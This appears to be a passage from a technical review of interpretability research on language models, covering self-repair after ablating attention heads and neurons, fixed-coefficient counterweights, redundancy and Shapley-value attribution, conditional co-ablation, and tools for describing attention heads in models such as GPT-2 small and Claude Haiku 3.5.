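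Small sets of neurons also did a large share of the repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects. The logit then falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, even though each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. Which neurons helped depended on the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

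LayerNorm and these opposing neurons don't act only when another component is ablated. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small seem closer to doing so, but Rushing and Nanda found that they sometimes move names on general text with nothing ablated. The backup heads also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggested that many heads can respond to the same sign that a name is needed, and that the earliest of them usually acts on it and cancels it. This fits a finding by McDougall and colleagues that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. But not every head can work this way, since induction heads and previous-token heads, for instance, don't seem to have backups.

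### Ablation as one point on a scale

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that a later component that seems to compensate for an earlier one was already responding to it before the ablation, by a fixed amount for each unit of signal, and that the ablation changes only the amount of signal. An ordinary ablation study can't test this because it compares only two states, with the earlier component present or absent, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps.

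They gave models short factual statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and they kept the pairs that the model judged correctly. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that together carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They called these neurons the core.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a given statement, and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

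$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation. At $\lambda = -1$ it has its activation from the partner statement, which points to the wrong verdict. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between these two values, so it carries no information about which statement is in the prompt. So $\lambda$ measures how much of the signal is left, and negative values mean the signal is reversed.

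While holding the core at a given $\lambda$, they measured the contribution $E(\lambda)$ of a later component. They did this by swapping its activation for the one it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core adjusted to match, and recording how far the lead of the correct verdict shrank. A positive $E$ means that the component supports the correct verdict, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. For $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, they claim that

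$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is a fixed coefficient that sets how the component responds to the core's signal. The component is a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative, meaning it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if $\gamma$ is positive, meaning it passes that signal on.

Take a made-up component with own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −0.5, and compare it with one that really does switch on when the signal disappears:

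| $\lambda$ | Core's signal | Fixed coefficient: $0.5 - 0.5\lambda$ | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Half left | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | Gone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | Reversed | 1 | 0.5 |

The component in the third column is at 0 in the intact network because its own contribution of 0.5 and its response of −0.5 to the core cancel out. It is never dormant, and it follows the same formula in every row. An experimenter who only removed the signal completely would see either component go from 0 to 0.5 and might call it a dormant backup. Only a measurement at $\lambda$ = 0.5 or −1 distinguishes the third-column component from a switch.

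Real counterweights don't usually cancel so exactly. One neuron in Mistral-7B contributes −0.39 on its own and has a $\gamma$ of −0.40, so in the intact model it opposes the correct verdict by 0.79. Removing the core's signal cuts that opposition by about half, to 0.39. The change of 0.40 would look like compensation, even though the neuron still favors the wrong answer.

### How well the fixed coefficient fits

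The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights to choose the components in advance, picking those whose output most strongly raises or lowers the logits of words related to truth or falsity. Most were single neurons, and the others were parts of attention heads or MLP layers. The core could affect 81 of them, and 68 of these had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may be quite different among components in general, because these were selected for their effect on truth-related words.

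The figure of 68 includes every component whose response to the core had a detectable slope, whether or not that response followed a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity separately by fitting a line to each component's measurements at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1, then using it to predict new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the range over which the component's contribution varied, and the lines accounted for between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted the new points considerably better but hardly changed the estimates of $\gamma$. These results count against an abrupt switch in most of the components, though they don't show that the response is exactly linear. Once the signal was more than fully reversed, most responses leveled off and the formula no longer held.

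A negative $\gamma$ also doesn't mean that a component opposes the correct answer in the intact model. A direction in one of Mistral's attention heads has a $\gamma$ of −0.08 but an own contribution of 0.30, so it normally supports the correct verdict by about 0.22. When the core's signal is removed, the direction supports that verdict a little more. This is fairly close to what people mean by a backup, although the direction counts as a counterweight under the formula.

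Ahmad and colleagues then tested the indirect-object circuit, which was already published, so they hadn't chosen the model, the task or the heads. They used 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and varied the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where they could respond. Seven of them had a reliable slope and a roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was the negative name mover 10.7, with a $\gamma$ of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head.

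Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. When the team controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, that response became nearly straight and its $\gamma$ almost quadrupled, from −0.07 to −0.27. The coefficient is therefore fixed only as long as the rest of the network is free to respond as usual. The count of seven isn't entirely firm either. When the team left out the measurement at $\lambda = 1$, two of the ten heads no longer passed the test, while a head in an earlier layer, which the name movers can't affect, did pass.

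If $\gamma$ is a standing property of the network, it should be reflected in the weights. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches a direction the component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have a $\gamma$ of larger magnitude, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This makes it less likely that the coefficients are an artifact of the experiment. But the match doesn't predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as strongly with the component's contribution in the intact model as with $\gamma$.

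Ahmad and colleagues tested the formula only on these two tasks, each time at a single answer token. They acknowledge that some components elsewhere might have a coefficient near zero in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, and their results don't rule this out.

### How the ablation method changes the measured repair

On this account, every standard ablation sets $\lambda$ to some value, but the experimenter doesn't choose that value. Suppose a core neuron activates at 6 on a true statement and at 2 on its false partner. The table shows what each method would do to the neuron on the true statement, and how the made-up component with own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −0.5 would respond.

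| Method | Core's new activation | $\lambda$ | Later component's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resampling from a similar true statement | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Resampling from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | Outside the range where the formula holds |

The apparent repair is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the method and on which replacement the experimenter draws. Here, zero ablation more than reverses the signal instead of just removing it. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference statements are balanced, but it can be extreme when a neuron's activations on the two statements are close. In GPT-2 small, it pushed head 9.6 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed could come from such differences,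 but Ahmad and colleagues left that question to future work.

The method also affects how much LayerNorm contributes. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation reduced LayerNorm's divisor on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all. In the true/false experiments, LayerNorm's rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. Moving one or two neurons toward another natural value needn't shorten the residual stream much, but deleting a whole head's output often does.

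More generally, ablation can give later components inputs that no text would produce. Even resample ablation combines a real output from one text with a residual stream from another. Training adjusted the later components to work with combinations that do occur, so their response to an impossible one may be erratic and have little to do with their normal operation. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. After finding the LayerNorm effect, they suspected that many cases might be side effects of unnatural inputs. They recommended avoiding zero ablation, holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed, or using path patching to alter less of the network.

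### Whether backup heads switch on

The fixed-coefficient account fits the negative name mover 10.7 well, but the evidence on the backup heads is more mixed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the logit difference depended on each backup head, both in the intact GPT-2 small and after ablating the name movers. Six of the original eight backup heads lie in layers 10 and 11, so both teams measured them:

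| Backup head | $\gamma$ (Ahmad and colleagues) | Change in effect after ablating the name movers (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.127 | From −0.36 to +0.24 |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | From +0.05 to +0.31 |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Up by 0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | At most 0.02 |
| 10.6 | −0.012, not reliably different from zero | Up by 0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004, not reliably different from zero | At most 0.02 |

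In both experiments, heads 11.2 and 10.2 respond most and 10.1 hardly responds. Head 11.2 hurts the task in the intact model, so "counterweight" describes it better than "dormant backup". Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the original eight, have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Wang and colleagues selected heads for their direct effect after the ablation, so these three may have been included even if their effects hadn't increased. But the later study measured total effects, so it doesn't rule out an increase in their direct effects.

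Head 10.6 is the hardest to explain with a fixed coefficient. It barely responds when Ahmad and colleagues vary two name movers, but removing all three increases its effect, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that its direct contribution then triples from 0.07 to 0.21. These results may not conflict, because exchanging names changes which name the name movers favor, while ablation removes their support for any name. A head that responded to how strongly the network favors a name, regardless of which one, would respond more to the ablation than to the exchange.

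Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source of repair contributed in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They zeroed the outputs of the ten heads that most strongly supported the correct name, and the rest of the network made up for 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this 0.97, weaker opposition from heads like 10.7 contributed 0.32 and rescaling about 0.14. The largest share, 0.51, came from changes in all the other heads and MLP layers. Some of these components may also be counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' sense. Gupta and colleagues didn't vary the signal in steps, so they couldn't rule this out.

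They tested what the backup heads respond to by removing the name-copying heads' output only from the input of selected later heads in the Pythia models, leaving it in place everywhere else. The backup heads' contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, although they had risen after a full ablation. So these heads seem to respond to changes that reach them through other parts of the network. A fixed coefficient could still describe the overall response, since $\gamma$ includes indirect routes. But a match between the weights of two components would not explain the response, and the coefficient would be a property of the whole chain of components, not just the backup head.

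### Which senses of "role" self-repair affects

Self-repair doesn't change the input-output rules of the remaining components, because ablating one component leaves the others' weights unchanged. Even if a backup head switches on, it is following a fixed rule that includes a threshold. The two accounts differ on the shape of the response and on whether the component was already active, so confirming either one wouldn't show that a head had acquired a new rule.

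Contribution is the sense of "role" most affected, because it depends on the rest of the network and on the comparison. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head 9.9's output in a normal run with its output from a three-name sentence, the logit difference fell by only 0.29. When they put the head's normal output into a run on the three-name sentence, the logit difference rose by 2.58. Both figures correctly measure the head's contribution, but in different contexts. Similarly, a backup head's contribution after an ablation doesn't show what it contributes when nothing is missing. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of which component should count as responsible in such cases, the one that normally has the effect or the ones that make up for its loss.

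The gap between these measurements also depends on the model, so an ablation that does little harm in a small model may do real damage in a larger one. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the same data, ablating enough name-copying heads in each to directly remove 0.5 from the logit difference. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for slightly more than the entire loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. Components in the larger model still compensated for some of the loss, and preventing 34 heads from adjusting increased the damage.

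A component's typical behavior is what it does in the intact network, so self-repair doesn't change it, but a label based on self-repair can misdescribe it. The label "backup name mover" can wrongly suggest that a head is idle until something fails. Such heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, and in the indirect-object task head 11.2 lowers the correct name's score even when nothing has been removed.

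For the selected role, self-repair raises the question of whether training produced any component in order to compensate for others. The dropout explanation doesn't explain self-repair in the Chinchilla model. The DeepMind team also conjectured that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would make it useful for others to take over, but they didn't test this. If most repair comes from rescaling and weaker opposition, training need not have selected anything for repair. The opposing heads could exist for some other reason, such as correcting earlier layers that favor a name too strongly. Gupta and colleagues found some support for this in copies of four Pythia models saved during training, where the opposition broadly rose and fell with how much the earlier layers overfavored the name. They couldn't tell from this correlation whether one caused the other.

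## Removing several components together: redundancy and shared credit

Consider a network with two parts, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, removing the parts gives these losses:

| Removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |

A researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the network fails without them.

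Two different arrangements give this same table. In overdetermination, A and B both send a signal of 1, and a later step produces the right answer if it receives at least one signal. In pre-emption, B is a backup that sends 0 while A is sending its signal and 1 once A is gone. The losses are the same in both arrangements, so total effects can't show which parts contributed to the right answer in the intact network.

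An experimenter can tell overdetermination from pre-emption by freezing B, which means recording B's signal in the intact network and then holding B at that value while removing A. The network still succeeds under overdetermination, where the recorded value is 1, but fails under pre-emption, where it is 0.

### Causes that a single ablation misses

Ablating a component tests whether the network's behavior would have been different without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this test to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In the standard problem case, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either would have broken the bottle alone, so the breaking depends on neither throw. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it alone breaks the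 bottle, but the breaking still doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Lewis accepted that something can be a cause without this kind of dependence, but a single ablation tests only for dependence.

According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), overdetermining causes are, in standard usage, causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. Identifying them therefore requires a theory of causation that specifies what counts as contributing. They are easier to identify in a neural network than in an everyday event such as a bottle breaking, because researchers can read and change every intermediate value in the network.

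Two neurons might both raise a third neuron's activation, which levels off once either of them is active. Removing only one of the two then makes little difference. The two neurons may detect different things. Mueller imagines one that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions they could look interchangeable, and a researcher would need to test them on other kinds of text to tell them apart.

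If circuits are missing such components, the omissions may not be random. Mueller suggests that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and published circuits would then tend to lack the more redundant kinds. On this view, pre-emption should be easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others begin to matter. But this assumes that the researcher has found the first component. In the two-part example, removing A doesn't reduce performance, because B makes up for the loss. An ablation study would find A only if B made up for just part of the loss, or if the study measured direct effects, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

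Mueller's main remedy is to ablate a component where it is normally active and also to inject its activation where it isn't. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend testing in both directions.

How often this happens is less clear. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output the same way, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds a cutoff, which could exclude a whole group of components with small, overlapping effects.

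### Copies and substitutes

Parts that can replace one another may be copies, or they may be different structures that give the same result. Biologists often reserve "redundancy" for copies and call the other case "degeneracy". In *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy occurs throughout biology. In the genetic code, for example, different triplets of bases specify the same amino acid. They noted that structures that do the same thing in one context may do different things in another.

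Two copies of a component follow the same input-output rule, so if one can replace the other on one task, it can do so on every task. Degenerate components follow different rules that give the same result on a given task, so they may not be interchangeable on others. The backup name movers seem to include both kinds, since only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Ablation on a single task can't distinguish the two kinds, so it isn't enough to establish that two components have the same role.

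Whole sets of components can be degenerate too. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) examined a simulation of the neurons that control walking in a fly, and counted a set of neurons as sufficient if its walking rhythm stayed within a chosen tolerance of the full network's. A previously published circuit of 148 neurons easily met this criterion, with an average loss of 0.017, but removing any one of its three interneurons (the neurons between input and motor output) made it fail.

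At a tolerance of 0.05, the search found no other sufficient circuit of this size, but at 0.10 it found others. One neuron outside the circuit could partly substitute for an interneuron, reducing the loss from 0.912 to 0.078 when it took the interneuron's place. That loss is within the 0.10 tolerance but not the 0.05 one, so whether the circuit is unique depends on how much error the researcher accepts.

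*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar result for transformers. When researchers vary the inputs, a search algorithm may return circuits that have different components but are interchangeable in function. The paper calls this "phantom specialization". Each circuit can look specialized for one kind of input, even though it is one of several that the search could have returned.

### Shapley values and what they average away

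If either A or B is enough, it seems wrong to give both of them zero credit. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, and Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, adapted it to networks. The idea is to remove the parts one after another until none is left, record how much performance falls at each removal, and average over all possible orders. For part $i$ of a network with $n$ parts, the Shapley value is

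$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(K_{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(K_{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders of removal, $K_\pi$ is the set of parts that remain just after $i$ is removed, and $v$ gives the network's performance with only a given set of parts.

In the two-part example, removing A first doesn't change performance, and then removing B lowers it by 1, so B gets credit for the whole drop. In the opposite order, A gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each part a Shapley value of 0.5. In general, Shapley values add up to the performance of the whole network (if a network with no parts scores 0), interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part whose removal never changes performance gets 0.

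This is fairer than giving both parts nothing, but the average discards the pattern that made the example difficult:

| How A and B work | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row. The last column, the interaction, separates the rows. It is the loss from removing both parts minus the losses from removing each alone:

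$$\gamma_{AB} = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

where $D$ is the loss. Mahdavi and colleagues use a more general version that can start from a network with other parts already missing. A positive interaction means that each part covers for the other, while a negative one means that losing either part already does much of the damage. Overdetermination and pre-emption both belong in the top row, so the interaction can't distinguish between them.

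Researchers use conflicting terms for the sign of an interaction. Mahdavi and colleagues call a neuron "synergistic" if removing it alone does little harm but removing it together with another neuron does a lot. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, calculate the interaction from what the parts contribute, not from the harm done by removing them. This reverses the sign, and they call the same case "redundancy".

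*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses "redundancy" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that features' effects overlap. In Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, removing two related features together had about 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59 times the summed effect. If the features could stand in for one another, removing them together would have had more than the summed effect, which happened in only 7 of 5,000 measurements on three features. The overlap therefore isn't evidence that one feature can take over when another is removed.

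Shapley values also shrink as the number of substitutes grows. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where each string player has a small value because the others cover for a missing one, although the section's values can add up to a large total. If ten parts were interchangeable, each would get a tenth of the credit, and a researcher who kept only parts above a cutoff might discard all ten.

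### A neuron that ranks first and isn't needed

Fakhar and Hilgetag applied both single removals and Shapley values to a network of 19 neurons that played the video game *Space Invaders*. They produced it with an evolutionary algorithm that selected its connections as well as their strengths. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. They estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal, because the number of subsets doubles with each added part. (For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$.)

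Removing neuron 0 alone made almost no difference, but it ranked first by Shapley value. Cutting only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, yet removing the whole neuron cut that connection and ten others with almost no effect.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting the self-connection makes neuron 0 overactive, so the player stops moving. Cutting the excitatory input as well restores normal play. Neuroscientists call it the Sprague effect when a second lesion undoes the harm of a first.

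Mueller discusses an example with the same structure, from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the game-playing network, the excitatory input corresponds to the boulder and the self-connection to the ducking. Dependence doesn't always carry through a chain, so a component may strongly affect a later one that the output depends on, even though the output doesn't depend on the earlier component.

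The Shapley values partly reflect this. The self-connection gets a high positive value and the excitatory input a negative one, even though cutting the input alone has no effect. But the values don't reveal the mechanism. To find it, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to measure the interaction between the two connections and then examine the neurons' activity during play.

Neuron 0's first place is also hard to interpret. Removing it from the intact network barely reduces performance, so its high value must come from networks that were already damaged. On average, a given part is removed after about half of the others. For a language model, training would never have adjusted most of these partial networks, and nobody would use them. A Shapley value is therefore an average contribution over many states of the rest of the network, and it can differ greatly from the part's contribution in the state the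 researcher cares about.

### Effects that grow after a removal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* keeps the question narrower. Given that a known set of components $S$ has been lost, which other components matter more than they did before? The method ablates each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact network and once after removing $S$, and scores it by the growth in its effect:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present})$$

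Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the resulting change in the logits, weighted so that changes to likely tokens count more. In the two-part example, with A as the known set, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 after A is removed, so B's growth is 1. Removing an irrelevant part C has no effect in either case, so its growth is 0.

The paper proves that common measurements on the intact network can fail to separate B from C. Suppose that the network's support for the right answer is

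$$r = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the known set is present and 0 if it is gone, and $b$ is the backup's activation. Let the irrelevant part have activation $c$, which doesn't appear in the formula, and let both activations be 1.

In the intact network, $q = 1$, so $r = 1$ whatever the value of $b$. Ablating either the backup or the irrelevant part alone changes nothing. The gradient of $r$ with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$, and the gradient with respect to $c$ is also 0. The two parts have the same activation, single-ablation effect and gradient, so any score based on those three measurements is the same for both. But ablating the known set makes $q = 0$ and $r = b$, so $r$ then depends entirely on the backup and still not on the irrelevant part.

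The proof shows that such a network can exist, and it covers only those three measurements. A researcher can also inspect a head's attention or weights without removing anything. In GPT-2 small, the known backup heads attend to the correct name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads, on average. Ranking heads by this attention finds the backup heads about as well as co-ablation does, though the researcher must already know what a name mover looks like.

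### The name movers and their backups

GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit gives a diluted version of the 0, 0, 1 table. The logit difference on the prompts used for co-ablation was 2.57, and zero ablation gave these losses:

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed singly | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
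| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven components together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined, while for random sets of the same size the damage roughly added up. The two groups therefore compensate for each other when one is removed. But about half of the logit difference remained after all eleven were removed, so other components must also support the task.

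Those other components also do much of the repair. When the researchers removed the name movers, the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a slightly larger increase. Some of that increase is probably due to weaker opposition from heads such as 10.7.

The backups' initial 0.57 also means that they weren't dormant. To see how much their response mattered, the researchers removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. (The two figures match by coincidence.) Part of the backups' support thus seems to have been there all along, as in overdetermination, while part appeared only after the removal, as in pre-emption. The second part grew gradually. As the researchers turned the name movers down in quarter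 steps, the average loss from ablating a backup head rose in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.104, which fits the fixed-coefficient account better than a switch.

Co-ablation scored 0.941 at finding backup heads, compared with 0.665 for the best standard measure computed on the intact network. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Despite the high score, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight candidates, and six were in the top 20 of 141.

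The comparison also favors co-ablation because it receives the three name movers as a starting point and the standard scores don't. When the researchers computed a standard gradient-based score before and after removing the name movers and took the difference, it reached 0.938. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the two states, not from how the effect is measured.

Co-ablation can extend a partly known circuit, but it can't find the first components, because it has to start from the right set. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

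Evidence from other behaviors is weaker. Across twelve cases in GPT-2 small, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried, measured by freezing the head. The researchers also tested eight other models on continuing a repeated sequence. After four induction heads were removed, removing ten more chosen by growth did more damage in every model than removing ten random heads. Averaged over model families, it did 6.7 times as much damage. But choosing heads by a gradient-based score computed on the intact models did 6.9 times as much, so the case in the proof, where measurements on the intact model are useless, may not be typical.

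### Every subset of twelve neurons

If a group of components is small enough, researchers can test every combination. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The study was prompted by a demonstration from the company Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King*.

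Yavuz used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the answer to the first step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. If the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", its answer had flipped. Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer, but the selected groups usually did, and seldom needed all 12 neurons:

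| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

When changing 12 neurons flips a model's answer, in many cases changing a different group, with no neurons in common, would flip it too. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needs those 12.

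This differs from overdetermination, though. The neurons' effects were fairly close to additive: a subset's effect was on average about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Suppose that each of 12 neurons shifts the logit difference by exactly 1. If the logit difference favors "Scar" by 3.5, any four neurons will flip the answer, and the group contains three non-overlapping sets of four. If it favors "Scar" by 7.5, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. In both cases, patching any neuron alone would reveal its effect.

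Yavuz's results follow this pattern. When the model's preference for the right answer was below 4 logits, 13 of 15 flipped questions had non-overlapping subsets that sufficed, compared with 4 of 13 above that cutoff. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, which calls for some caution about the exact numbers. Yavuz also picked the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, which would tend to leave out neurons like A and B, whose effect appears only when a researcher removes both.

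The effect was also not entirely specific to Simba. Activations from an unrelated two-step question typically reduced the preference for the right answer by 85% to 92%. That was usually not enough to flip the answer, though some answers did flip. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the other one.

A separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B shows that a group of neurons can have clear effects and still be misleading. The model had to choose which of two cities was the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The combined effect of the 12 was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. The effects also held on rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions. A researcher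 could easily have concluded that these neurons were for recalling capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly constant, typically differing by 0.12 from their average on other questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a steady signal that the model relied on, not information about any particular country.

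The neurons contribute to the behavior, since the model does worse when they are set to zero. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions preserves whatever those questions have in common, so the neurons might still carry information about capitals in general, questions with two options, or something unrelated to the task. To find out which, a researcher would have to see what they do on other kinds of text.

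## What attention heads do across ordinary text

Researchers can study a head's typical behavior without choosing a task first. They can run a model over a broad sample of text, record where the head attends and what it writes, and look for a description that fits the whole sample. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes the more common approach of picking a task, finding the heads that matter for it, and naming them after it.

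Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool that they built at Anthropic for this purpose, with case studies of four heads in the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool displays passages in which a head attends strongly and marks which earlier token each token attends to. It can also break down a single link between two positions. If each residual stream is roughly a sum of learned features, the comparison through $W_{QK}$ that sets the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes a sum over pairs of features:

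$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^{T} W_{QK}\, d_b$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $f_a(i)$ is how active that feature is at position $i$. The largest terms suggest why the head linked the two positions. A similar sum breaks down what the head copies. The features came from a dictionary of 10 million.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

The simplest case was an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token earlier and copying it. Luger and colleagues found literal copying mostly in early layers and looser matching in the middle layers, where heads matched words across languages or matched "aunt" with "uncle". One head matched sounds. In a poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest pair of features was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break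 after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as a literal induction head would.

Earlier work at Anthropic had studied the second head, which is in an early layer, for its role in computing the width of a line of text. It attends from each line break to the previous one. On general text, it also attends between the parts of a year and between the pieces of a long word. The model receives a year such as 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviors covered most of the passages the researchers examined. When the researchers plotted the head's internal vectors along the few directions of greatest variation, the three behaviors formed separate clusters.

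Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this head does several unrelated things. They say a more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one of the jobs and together reproduce the original, but they haven't done this. Their account of how the head responds to years was also incomplete. When they changed the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, and nothing in the passages or the features had suggested a cutoff.

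The third head, "answer selection", was described more generally after it was observed on a wider range of text. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct option and copies its label. But none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. In dialogues and sentiment-classification prompts, it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant.

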